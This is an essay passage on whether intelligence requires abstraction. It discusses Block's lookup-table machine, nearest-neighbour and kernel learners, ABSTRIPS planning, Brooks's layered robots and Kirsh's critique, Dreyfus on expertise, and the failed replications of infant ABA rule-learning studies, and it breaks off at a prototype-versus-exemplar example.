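In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a machine that looks up stored replies could keep up a conversation. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, so each extra second multiplies the number of likely conversations by about 100,000. Even a store that filled the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit of space far smaller than any particle), would run out of room after 37 seconds. Making its radius ten times larger would add about half a second. The limit falls to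 27 seconds if a signal has to reach the stored reply and return in time, and to under six seconds for a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre.

Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. Posting on a web forum as NedBlock (2010), he agreed that the machine is impossible but said his point was conceptual. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse, but it does not provide an example of an intelligent system that could exist.

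The obvious ways to make the table smaller bring abstraction back in. McDermott imagines a judge who says his name is Pradeep and later asks what it is. The full table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer would prefer to store the name in a labelled slot and use the same branch for everybody, which means ignoring the differences between names until the judge asks. The programmer could also let two conversation histories share everything that follows them, but McDermott points out that this amounts to "forgetting" how they differ.

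Block also describes a device that needs no table. It starts from the position and velocity of every particle in a person's body and calculates how the particles will move, and therefore how the person's fingers will move on the keyboard. He doubts that this device would be intelligent either. It doesn't group physical states together, but if the person's brain contains invariant representations, the simulation reproduces them as patterns among the simulated particles. It is therefore a poor candidate for a system without abstraction.

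### Who did the abstracting

One objection is that the table's programmers did the thinking. Block makes a similar point with the story of Jones, who seems brilliant at playing chess against two grandmasters at once until people learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. If the programmers used their own concepts to decide what Aunt Bertha would say, the table depends on their abstractions.

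However, Block thinks the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple. The answers also don't have to be thought up by anyone. Pruss (2024) imagines a table of the replies that a woman called Alice would give to every possible series of questions, and observes that this requires only that there be a fact about what she would say, even if nobody knows it. Those facts still depend on how Alice thinks, whereas a table that matched her replies by pure chance would not.

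McDermott proposes a way to fill in the table without programmers who act out the replies. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to pass the test. It stores her beliefs, such as that her husband is called Herb, and updates them after each message. A second program, which needs no understanding, works out how the model would answer every possible first message and how its stored beliefs would change. It does the same for every possible second message, and so on to the end of the hour-long test. The result is a list of histories and replies. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a computer, routinely make small changes of this type to speed programs up. McDermott sees no step at which the model would stop being intelligent, so he concludes that if the model has mental states, the table has them too.

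This conclusion doesn't follow. A heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes enough grains, even if no single grain makes the difference. Here, the model loses its single belief about Herb, which it had used for every question about Bertha's husband. As McDermott explains, the reply "Herb" ends up in a huge number of separate branches, and the stored beliefs are no longer needed. The model used those beliefs to work out the replies, so this table also depends on abstraction that took place elsewhere, as any table would unless it arose by accident.

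### Many histories with the same reply

Even an accidental table would give the same reply to many different histories, by the same counting argument as for the robot's commands. There are $10^{200}$ histories and only $10^{80}$ possible replies, so at least one reply must serve $10^{120}$ or more histories. Replies repeat even more often if the conversation is sensible, since "Herb" is a good answer to a question about Bertha's husband whatever the judge said earlier about the weather.

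The table could give a different reply to every conversation by ending each reply with a serial number for the history so far. That number would need about 200 digits, and the judge would soon notice. The table therefore has to give some conversations the same reply, or it would fail at the task that made it seem intelligent.

### Answering by the nearest stored case

A lookup table has an entry for every input it will ever receive. A nearest-neighbour learner stores only the cases it has seen. When given a new case, it calculates the distance to each stored case and returns the answer for the nearest one. It forms no rule or average. Some psychologists hold that people categorise things in a similar way, by comparing them with remembered examples, called exemplars.

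Suppose the learner has stored two mushrooms and now meets a third.

| Mushroom | Width of cap | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cm | 40 g | edible |
| B | 10 cm | 30 g | poisonous |
| New | 9 cm | 38 g | ? |

A common way to measure distance is to square the difference in each feature, add the squares and take the square root. The new mushroom differs from A by 4 cm and 2 g, so the distance is $\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.5$. Its distance from B is $\sqrt{1^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.1$. A is nearer, so the learner classifies the new mushroom as edible.

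If the learner measures caps in millimetres, the distance from A becomes $\sqrt{40^2 + 2^2} \approx 40$ and the distance from B becomes $\sqrt{10^2 + 8^2} \approx 13$. The answer is now "poisonous", although the mushrooms and the algorithm are the same. Changing the unit made differences in width count ten times as much, so weight has almost no effect on the answer.

A measure that counts every detail equally still involves this choice. Suppose the distance between two black-and-white images is the number of pixels that differ, and one image, 100 by 100 pixels, has a black line one pixel wide running from top to bottom. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 200 pixels, while erasing it changes only 100. By this measure, the image is closer to a blank page than to an image of the same line one pixel away. To recognise lines from a few examples, a learner needs a measure that gives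 less weight to their position.

The nearest-neighbour learner keeps all the details of its cases but still ignores some differences when it compares them. If a designer chose the similarity measure, the designer decided which differences to ignore. A learner could instead do part of the abstracting itself by trying several measures and keeping the one that best predicts cases it has set aside.

### Domingos on neural networks

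Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that neural networks are also comparers of this sort. A kernel machine is a relative of the nearest-neighbour learner that compares a new input $x$ with all its stored examples $x_i$ and combines the results:

$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity, $a_i$ sets how much example $i$ counts, and $b$ is a starting value. Domingos proves that a network trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting its weights, gives outputs of this form when each adjustment is small enough.

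Each adjustment also shifts the network's output for $x$, and an example contributes more to the shift if its own output depends on the weights in the same way. The final output is therefore the untrained network's output plus all the shifts due to each example. The kernel adds up the match between $x$ and an example $x'$ over the whole course of training:

$$K(x, x') = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x')\, dt$$

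Here $\nabla_w y(x)$ lists how sensitive the output for $x$ is to each weight. Domingos thinks this result casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations. In his view they memorise the data and match new inputs against it, using features that their designers built in.

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a paper on Domingos's theorem, explains that kernel machines are easy to interpret because, with a common type of kernel, the closest samples "are those responsible for the response". This explanation fits neural networks less well. In an ordinary kernel machine, each example's weight $a_i$ is fixed after training. Domingos notes that in his version both $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the new input, so the network is not a fixed list of cases with fixed influence.

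"Closest" also means something different here. In Domingos's example, the peaks of a sine wave can be any distance apart but are all close by his measure, so the measure does not depend on where they are. The measure is also calculated from the network's own weights and layers, so if those layers contain an edge detector, the detector affects which images count as similar. The theorem therefore gives another description of what the network computes, and does not show that the network lacks invariant representations.

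The network also does not keep its examples as separate records. Domingos says they are superimposed in the weights and take up no more space as their number grows. With enough examples, a network of fixed size and precision must lose some of the differences between them. He leaves open whether the result holds for larger training steps and for all variants of gradient descent.

### Borges's Funes

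In Borges's 1942 story "Funes the Memorious", a young man, Ireneo Funes, falls from a horse and afterwards perceives and remembers everything. He can reconstruct a whole day from memory, but this takes a whole day. It bothers him that the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog he saw from the front at 3:15. He gives thousands of numbers their own unsystematic names. He also considers a language like the one Locke had rejected, with a separate name for every stone and bird, but gives it up because it seems too general. The narrator suspects that Funes was not very good at thinking, because thinking means forgetting differences.

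Abstraction does not require losing information. A hospital can count its patients over 60 without deleting their names, because it can ignore a detail for one purpose and keep it for another. Borges's character Funes, who forgets nothing, seems unable to disregard what he remembers.

Forgetting does not guarantee abstraction. Randomly deleting half the pixels in a photograph of a dog does not bring it closer to a general idea of a dog. Forgetting can help when memory or time is short, because it leaves fewer cases to store and search. A nearest-neighbour learner has to search everything it has kept, and Borges's Funes, who remembers everything, would be slow for the same reason.

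In the story, Funes also abstracts more than the narrator admits. Funes learns English, French, Portuguese and Latin. To object that the dog keeps one name from one minute to the next, he has to recognise that people are applying the name to the same dog. Real people with exceptional memory, such as the man the psychologist Alexander Luria studied, are better evidence than Funes, because a fictional character can only illustrate a claim about memory, not test it.

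### Which senses of abstraction each one avoids

| System | Shared responses | Invariant representations | Recombinable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Only in its input | No |
| Nearest-neighbour learner | Yes | Usually | No |
| Funes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to judge by his languages |

The lookup table has no single internal state that stands for the name of Bertha's husband. If he turned out to be called Frank, a person would correct one belief and then answer every question about him differently, but in the table somebody would have to change the reply in every branch that mentions him. The table also has no concept of red that it could apply to a piano, although it would answer questions about red pianos perfectly. Tests with new combinations would therefore not reveal that the concept is missing, and someone would have to look inside the machine to find out.

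The exception in the machine's input comes from Block's proposal to extend it to a robot. He rounds the sensory signals to keep the number of possible inputs finite, so 0.111 might become 0.11. Slightly different signals can give the same rounded value, and that value drives what the robot does, so it is an invariant representation, though a very modest one.

A nearest-neighbour learner has something similar whenever it picks a single stored case. Many different mushrooms give the same result, "nearest to A", and that result determines the answer. A version that weighs all its stored cases, as a kernel machine does, may have no such state before the answer itself. Neither version can represent something new by combining the colour of one stored case with the shape of another. Without that ability, a learner could need a stored case near each of the $2^{100}$ combinations that Laurence and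 Margolis counted, unless its measure of similarity already ignored most of the features.

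## Symbolic programs and robots without world models

Nobody could build Block's lookup table because there are too many conversations to store. Early AI researchers faced a similar problem when they wrote planning programs, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. They solved it by having the program ignore most details at first and add them later.

### Planning by levels

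In the early 1970s, the Stanford Research Institute used a program called STRIPS to plan how a mobile robot would push boxes between rooms. STRIPS described each action by its effects and its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it. To push a box through a door, for example, the robot and the box must be in a room next to that door, the door must be open, and the robot must be beside the box. STRIPS treated all these preconditions as equally important, so it could spend a long time working out how to get the robot beside a box before determining whether the route led to the goal.

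Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, dealt with this by writing ABSTRIPS, a program that ranks preconditions before it plans. A person first puts the kinds of precondition in a rough order of importance. The program gives the top rank to anything that no action can change, such as whether an object is a box. For each of the others, in the person's order, it assumes that the more important preconditions already hold and checks whether a short plan could achieve this one. If so, the program treats the precondition as a detail and leaves its rank unchanged. Otherwise, it raises the rank.

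ABSTRIPS then outlines a plan using only the top-ranked preconditions. If a box in the kitchen belongs in the study, the outline might be "push the box into the hall, then push it into the study", as if every door were open and the robot were always beside the box. On the next pass, the program takes the doors into account and inserts "open the study door". On the last pass, it adds the robot's walk to the box. If it can't fill in a step, it goes back up a level and looks for another outline. Sacerdoti reported that ABSTRIPS solved tasks of this kind with much less search than STRIPS.

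A small calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose the robot can choose among ten actions at each point and needs 12 actions to finish. A program that searches all the sequences may have to examine $10^{12}$ of them. A program that plans by levels might first look for an outline of three steps, which means at most $10^3$ outlines, and then expand each step into four actions, which means at most $10^4$ sequences per step:

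$$10^3 + 3 \times 10^4 = 31{,}000$$

The advantage grows with the length of the plan. A 48-action plan needs one more level, at which the program expands each of the 12 actions into four smaller ones. That brings the total to 151,000 sequences, about five times as many for a plan four times as long, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check up to $10^{48}$. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that planning by levels can reduce a search that grows exponentially to one that grows linearly, but it says the assumptions behind the proof would be difficult to guarantee in general.

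The calculation above assumes that the program can expand each step independently. Suppose the robot has to carry a long ladder that must pass through both doors at once, and it has only one wedge to hold a door open. Either door is easy to open, so ABSTRIPS would count both as details, but the robot cannot keep both open. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* identifies this as a weakness of the ranking method, which implicitly assumes that the details are independent. When they aren't, ABSTRIPS can be slower than planning without levels. In the 12-action example, a program that had to try every combination of expansions would face up to $10^{12}$ combinations for a single outline, and up to $10^{15}$ across all thousand outlines.

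In some problems the levels separate cleanly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves: one of the largest disc, two of the middle disc and four of the smallest. A planner can choose the largest disc's move first and fill in the others afterwards, because smaller discs can always move without disturbing a larger one. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* describes an algorithm that finds this division by itself.

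These programs therefore abstract, and some of them choose what to leave out. At its top level, ABSTRIPS treats a kitchen as the same situation whether its door is open or closed. Its symbols can also be recombined, so the symbol for a door can appear in a plan for any room. Knoblock (1994) lists several other planners that plan at several levels of abstraction, among them GPS, one of the oldest problem-solving programs. But all of them choose among symbols that a programmer has provided, and ABSTRIPS could not have formed the concept of a door on its own.

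### Brooks's objection to ready-made descriptions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that researchers did the abstraction for these programs and left them the easy part, which was little more than search. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he discusses a standard planning problem in which a hungry person in a room with a chair has to reach a banana. Researchers describe the room to the program using symbols such as PERSON, CHAIR and BANANA, and facts such as that a person can stand on a chair, rather than giving it a photograph. By then they have already decided that the chair's height matters and its colour doesn't.

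In the same passage, Brooks calls abstraction "the essence of intelligence" and the hard part of the problem, though people often remember him as an opponent of it. He objected to people doing the abstraction for the program. Almost thirty years later, Konidaris made a similar complaint about the ready-made chessboard that AlphaZero received. But Konidaris wants robots to build their own descriptions of each task, while Brooks thought a robot could do without a description for most purposes.

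A later history of Brooks's work, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes one of his reasons. An insect can fly and navigate "with just a hundred thousand neurons", so he thought it could not be doing complex symbolic calculations. He also argued that reasoning must be fairly simple once perception and movement are in place, because life took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move about well, while human expertise appeared only in the last few thousand years.

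In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) offered another explanation of that timetable. He pointed out that language lets people pass on what they learn much faster than genes can. Culture may therefore have sped up the growth of human skills, in which case that speed would be little evidence of how simple reasoning is.

### Robots built in layers

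Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built robots to show how much a robot could do without a central description of the world. An ordinary robot of the time first built a model of its surroundings from its sensors, then planned a route through the model, and then moved. Brooks instead divided his robots by activity. Each activity had its own path from sensors to motors, and all the paths ran at the same time.

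His first robot of this kind had three layers:

| Layer | What it senses | What it does | How it affects the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Distances to nearby objects, by sonar | Steers away from objects and stops if one is straight ahead | There is none |
| Wander | A timer, and the same sonar distances | Picks a random direction about every ten seconds and adjusts it to miss obstacles | Replaces the steering command from Avoid |
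| Explore | Open space in the distance | Heads towards it and corrects for detours | Blocks the random direction and substitutes its own |

Each layer consisted of small finite-state machines, devices that have only a few internal states and switch between them when a signal arrives. A higher layer took control by replacing or blocking a signal on one of the wires below it, while the lower machines kept running as before. If someone stepped in front of the robot while it was heading for a distant corner, the sonar still turned it aside and the exploring layer later corrected the course, without any part of the robot comparing the two goals and choosing between them.

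The robot was given no map, but it wandered through offices and laboratories without bumping into people or furniture. A later robot called Herbert collected empty drink cans. One set of machines drove it up to anything shaped like a table. The arm began to reach out when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam of light between the fingers. The part that drove the wheels never sent the arm a signal that there was a can, because the arm could respond to the robot stopping instead. Brooks described this approach as using the world as its own best model.

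The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, brought a similar idea into homes. Early models had no map and covered most of the floor by bouncing off furniture, following walls and changing direction often. In 2015 iRobot began selling models that map the rooms, which helps the robot clean in straight rows and, after recharging, resume where it stopped. A robot can therefore clean a floor without a world model, though less efficiently.

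That agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires a world model only of agents that can reach goals several steps away. Brooks's robots mostly reacted to what was in front of them. They are weak counterexamples to the claim that intelligence requires abstraction, because they could do only a few things, in buildings with flat floors.

### What the wires carry

Kirsh's reply appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's paper. Kirsh was sympathetic to the robots and thought everyone would gain from finding out how much they could do. But he disagreed with Brooks's claim that people also do most things in this way. Kirsh gives the claimed share as 97 per cent of human activity.

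Kirsh first looked at the wiring of Brooks's robots. A wire that signals an edge is active for a whole class of pixel patterns that differ in many ways. Its activity often correlates with something in the world too, such as the real edge of a table. If correlation is enough for representation, Kirsh says, then the robots are full of representations. Such a wire also drives what the robot does, so it is an invariant representation, and in that sense the robots always used abstraction.

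Kirsh therefore asked whether they did without concepts. By concepts he means recombinable ones, such as a "red" that an agent can apply to both apples and paint. He does not count the edges, textures and depths that a vision system computes along the way, which he calls intermediate representations. These carry information from one stage of vision to the next, but the agent cannot store them in long-term memory, use them in thought or apply them to anything beyond the present moment. He thinks chimpanzees have concepts, dogs may have some elements of them, and praying mantises have none, though he offers no experiments to support this.

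The distinction matters because Brooks criticized the two as if they were the same. He had good reasons not to make a robot reason with sentences about chairs and people, since that was slow and often failed. Those reasons don't apply to a depth map, which records only how far away each visible surface is. But he wanted to avoid depth maps too. Each of his machines read only a small sample of the available signals, perhaps 10 or 20 bits, chosen for one task.

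Kirsh explains why such small samples can be enough. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can place a piece by looking for one distinctive corner and trying it in the gap, without working out the piece's whole shape. One correct placement never prevents another, so the player doesn't need to plan ahead. Similarly, a robot in a building where all the doors are alike might recognise a door by its top right and bottom left corners. This works as long as the robot stays upright and the doors remain alike.

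But someone has to discover that those two corners pick out doors, and for Brooks's robots the designers did. They decided which differences between scenes the robots would ignore. Brooks's charge against symbolic AI also applies to his own robots, because the researchers did much of the abstraction and built the results into the circuits. Kirsh makes this point about robots that recover well from failure. To prepare enough responses in advance, a designer would have to think about the task using concepts, but the finished circuit would not show that concepts had been needed.

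Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, similarly concluded that Brooks's systems have "as much or as little representation as traditional AI". Müller thinks they differ from traditional AI in having no central controller, and that this could be a promising route to intelligent agents, though not to conscious ones. If he is right, Brooks's robots are evidence about whether intelligence needs a central planner, which is a separate question from whether it needs abstraction.

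### What Kirsh thinks concepts add

Kirsh's argument about perception begins with finding the way back. A robot that acts without planning will make mistakes, and it can recover only if it can return to where it was. An animal can follow its own scent, but a creature that relies on sight has to recognise from behind a landmark it first saw from the front. A stored picture won't match what it now sees, so Kirsh concludes that it needs a record of the landmark that doesn't depend on where it was standing.

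Work in Brooks's own laboratory supports part of this. His student Maja Matarić built a robot called Toto that could return to places it had visited. It kept a map of landmarks to do this, such as "wall on the left" or "corridor", each linked to its neighbours. The map was spread over many small machines and no central planner read it, so it suited Brooks's design. It was still a world model, because it contained the information needed to predict which landmark Toto would reach next.

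Kirsh's other example from perception is grasping. People take hold of a heavy book and a paper cup differently, even when they haven't seen either one before. A robot that looked up the right grip in a table would need an entry for every combination of shape, hardness, smoothness and weight. With 100 shapes and ten grades of each of the other three, that would be 100,000 entries. It would be simpler to estimate the object's centre of mass and surface, and calculate the grip from those. Kirsh notes that such estimates are intermediate representations, not concepts, so this example supports only the need for invariant representations.

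The same is true of much of his argument about learning. Suppose a robot closes its hand when its sensors register a red streak and a shiny circle, because those features identify a can of Coke. A coffee cup has almost none of those features, though it is about as wide and just as easy to hold. The robot would need new circuits to pick up the cup, whereas one that represented width and shape could reuse its skill. Kirsh adds that no other way of making such similarities easy to notice was known. That was a fair report of the field in 1987, but it didn't prove that no other way was possible.

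Concepts in the full sense matter most in Kirsh's argument about control. Brooks's robots settled conflicts by a fixed order of priority. Kirsh compares this to someone who opens the refrigerator and takes food or drink depending on whether hunger or thirst is stronger. This works for two or three needs, but a person who turns down a dull breakfast for the promise of a five-course lunch is weighing taste, comfort, diet and a meal that isn't there yet. Kirsh thinks such a choice requires representing the options as lasting states of the world that the person can compare.

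He makes the same case about things going wrong. When the usual fixes fail, a radio repairer works out what might be causing the fault, because the same silence can have many causes that need different repairs. One of Brooks's robots would fall back on a simpler behaviour or stop. Advice is another example. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs expects to see a person on crutches and can recognise the friend from far away. To do this, the listener has to combine a familiar person with a property that person never had before. A robot without representations that it can combine in new ways has no obvious way to use the news.

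Kirsh accepts that reliable lower-level control underlies all these activities. When people make tea, pouring and stirring may need no more than the kind of machinery Brooks built, but deciding how many cups to put out for the guests, and how to arrange them so that the tray stays steady on the way to the next room, requires looking ahead. He says the 97 per cent figure depends on how one counts abilities, because human surroundings offer far more different things to do than an insect's.

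His argument is strongest for tasks that depend on something no amount of perception can reveal, such as next week's lunch. It is weaker where he can say only that it is hard to see how a system without concepts would manage. He also counted insects among the systems without concepts, which later experiments on bees have made less certain.

### Dreyfus on skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI on different grounds. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, describe how adults acquire a skill. A learner driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice, the driver starts to notice things the rules leave out, such as the sound of the engine. An expert no longer consults rules and just sees what to do. The Dreyfus brothers concluded that a program made of rules works like a beginner, and that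 adding more rules will not make it an expert.

They backed this up with an experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Although the sums took up nearly all his conscious attention, Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. This is evidence that strong players can find good moves without deliberate calculation. But the experiment involved only one player, and it tested how well he played while his attention was elsewhere, which doesn't show how his brain found the moves.

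Kirsh was arguing against Brooks, but he also gives a reason to doubt that people who act skillfully without deliberating are acting without concepts. A speaker chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds and is rarely aware of choosing. Yet nobody could explain what the speaker says without mentioning the speaker's concepts. If people can use concepts quickly and without noticing when they speak, they may do the same when they play chess or drive.

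Dreyfus answered this kind of reply by pointing out that a planet's path fits an equation, though the planet doesn't solve it. He concluded that behaviour that fits a rule is no evidence that anything inside is following one. The warning is fair, but it applies to both sides of the argument, because neither smooth performance nor the lack of conscious rules shows what goes on inside an expert.

On Dreyfus's account, experts do without rules that anyone could write down, but they still respond to many different situations in the same way. He thought that with experience an expert learns to divide situations into finer and finer classes, each of which calls for its own response, and these responses are probably very well chosen. An expert driver who slows down on many different wet bends, for example, is treating them alike.

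### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Brooks's criticism concerned descriptions that people wrote by hand. Many robots now run on large neural networks that learn from examples, so nobody has to tell them what a chair is. Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the usual method. A person guides a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. A robot trained this way can fold a towel, which is hard to describe because it can be crumpled in countless ways. The companies Figure and Tesla plan to go further and train humanoid robots mostly on video of people using their hands.

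The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that programs do better when their makers leave out human knowledge and rely on search and learning from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that people still supply some of the structure, even in the best-known successes. Speech recognition systems usually start by cutting the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splitting each slice into frequency bands. Engineers first developed such steps for telephone networks, to keep only what a listener needs to understand the words. In image recognition, convolutional networks apply the same detectors all over the picture, so they process a cat in the lower left corner the same way as one at the top. Language models receive text already divided into pieces from a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and parts of words.

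With each of these choices, engineers decide in advance that certain differences will not matter, such as where in the picture the cat is. In 1991 Brooks complained that researchers made such decisions themselves and left too little to the program. In 2025 he argued that learning succeeded partly because engineers had made some of them well. The two statements are consistent, since both treat deciding what to keep as the hard part, but in the later one he is much less opposed to people doing some of it.

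How much help a network needs is less clear than his three examples suggest. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers, which cut a picture into squares and build in much less about position than convolutional networks do. They matched the best convolutional networks after training on a very large number of images, so with enough data a network can learn some of what engineers used to build in.

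Brooks thinks the data needed for robot hands is missing. Nobody has a standard way to record, store and play back touch, as people have long had for sound and pictures. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies human touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and video records none of what they sense.

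One reader objected in the comments that people had said the same about language. Many researchers believed that a machine could not master words without access to the things they refer to, and language models then became fluent from text alone. The reader conceded that no comparable store of data exists for movement. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him. The woman with numb fingertips is also only partial evidence about robots, because she had learned the task with touch before losing it, whereas a robot could learn with other sensors from the start. Brooks says he doesn't object to other sensors, only to the plan to rely on ordinary cameras.

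He has since repeated his doubts as forecasts, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. In the middle of the year he added, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that no laboratory had shown a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He says the homes in the companies' films are sets with wide, clear paths and no people. Brooks knows the problem well because he founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also sells wheeled warehouse robots, and potential investors have asked him why they should pay for those if humanoids are about to take over. Even if his forecasts are right, poor sensors or a shortage of data could explain the robots' failure as well as a lack of abstraction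 could.

In his 2025 essay, Brooks briefly discusses what a robot should learn. Current methods mostly train a policy that goes straight from sensor readings to the next movement, much as his early robots did. He now suspects that people sometimes follow a plan made up of subtasks and use touch to adjust how they carry out each one. A person lighting a match might have something like an outline (take a match, turn it round, strike it) and fill in the finger movements by feel. Brooks suggests that a robot needs a way to learn both the plan and the adjustments. This resembles how ABSTRIPS planned the rooms before the doors, except that Brooks wants the robot to find the subtasks for itself.

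## Experiments on rule and category learning in people and animals

Psychologists have to work out from behaviour what goes on inside a baby or a bee. They usually teach the learner a pattern with one set of examples, then test whether it recognises the pattern in examples that are otherwise new. Success shows that the learner has generalised, but it is much harder to tell how.

### Babies and the ABA pattern

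In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues played two minutes of artificial speech to 16 seven-month-old babies. Some heard three-syllable sentences in an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The babies then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each sentence repeated from a speaker behind a flashing light until the baby looked away, so looking time measured the baby's interest. Fifteen of the babies looked longer when a sentence broke the pattern they had heard. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for those sentences and 6.3 seconds for the others.

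Because the test syllables were new, the babies could not have relied on how often one syllable follows another. Two more experiments, also with 16 babies each, addressed other simple explanations. In the first experiment, the order of voiced and unvoiced consonants had partly revealed the pattern, so the second used syllables without that cue. The third compared AAB with ABB, which babies could not tell apart just by noticing an immediate repetition, since both contain one. The results were much the same. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that babies can learn algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third", in which any syllable can fill the places.

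In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter on rules and neural networks, Marcus uses a puzzle for adults to explain why rules matter. People learn that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and are then asked what goes with 1111. Nearly everyone answers 1111, although 1110 fits the examples just as well because they all end in 0. People seem to be copying whatever they are given. They cannot be reusing a stored answer, because 1111 was not among the examples.

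Marcus accepts that people don't always generalise so freely. He describes an experiment in which people used a computer mouse to point at targets while the researchers secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. People adjusted their aim at those locations, but the adjustment shrank rapidly with distance from them, so they had not learned a correction that applied everywhere.

James McClelland, who had built the 1986 past-tense network with Rumelhart, and David Plaut replied to the baby experiments. They agreed that a statistical learner can generalise only if the new cases overlap with the old ones, but pointed out that the overlap can lie in how the brain encodes the sounds. Suppose a baby's hearing registers whether each syllable matches the one before it. Every AAB sentence becomes "same, different", and every ABB sentence becomes "different, same". A learner that only tracks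 what tends to follow what could tell these apart, whatever the syllables were. McClelland and Plaut also thought that differences in loudness or pitch might have revealed the pattern, since the experimenters did not report checking for them.

Apart from the suggestion about loudness and pitch, this reply still involves abstraction. A signal that is the same for "ba ba" and "li li", and that affects how long the baby looks, is an invariant representation. McClelland and Plaut accepted that most of their alternatives involve abstraction of some kind, but they disputed whether the babies also had a rule with places that anything could fill, which would be closer to a recombinable concept.

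### Attempts to repeat the result

Dozens of studies extended the experiment to other ages and materials. *Dog is a dog is a dog* (Saffran, Pollak and colleagues, 2006) found that seven-month-olds could learn the same patterns from pictures of dogs and cats, so the ability did not seem specific to language. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) combined the results of 63 experiments on 1,318 babies and found that they were most likely to learn from things that meant something to them, such as speech or familiar animals. It also notes that most infant studies are small and that positive results are easier to publish.

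Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the ABA and ABB experiment with the original recordings and 96 babies in four Dutch laboratories. The babies looked for an average of 6.6 seconds when a sentence broke the pattern and 6.5 seconds when it didn't. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that English speech sounds may have been so new to these babies that they attended to the sounds and missed their order. One laboratory also failed to randomise the test sentences, and another lost the last three trials for ten babies.

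A much larger study makes it harder to blame such details. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested babies aged five to 12 months in 30 laboratories and analysed the results of 650 of them. It used new syllables, chosen to sound distinct in many languages. The babies looked for about six seconds on average while hearing either kind of sentence, and the data were about 30 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Simulations run beforehand suggested that 400 babies would usually be enough to detect an effect about a tenth as large as the original ones.

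Visser and colleagues also looked for groups of babies that might have learned the pattern. Age, testing method and exposure to other languages made no difference. One laboratory had played the training sentences for four minutes by mistake, but its babies showed no sign of learning either. The 19 babies most like those in the original study, seven-month-olds learning English and tested by the same method, showed no effect, though that group is too small to be strong evidence by itself. *Brief Report*, a follow-up study, tested 86 of the babies twice, six months apart, and found no evidence of rule learning either time.

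The original experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that babies learn abstract rules from two minutes of speech. The new results do not rule out such learning, because looking time measures it only indirectly. A baby might notice a change in the pattern but not find it interesting. If some babies preferred the new pattern and others the familiar one, their preferences could cancel out in the average. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews ten years of these joint projects, describes limitations of current methods that larger samples alone cannot fix. Geambașu and colleagues point out that children eventually learn the grammar of their language, so they must become able to generalise rules at some age.

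### Prototypes and exemplars

Many everyday categories have no obvious rule. Most chairs have four legs and a back, but some have neither. According to prototype theories, people store a summary of a category, such as an average member, and compare new things with it. In exemplar theories, people store individual members and compare new things with all of them, like a nearest-neighbour learner in which every stored case has some influence.

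The two theories often give the same answer, but not always. Suppose someone has seen six leaves from two kinds of tree and now finds a leaf 13 cm long.

| Tree | Leaves seen | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cm, 5 cm and 12 cm | 7 cm |
| B | 8 cm, 9 cm and 10 cm | 9 cm |

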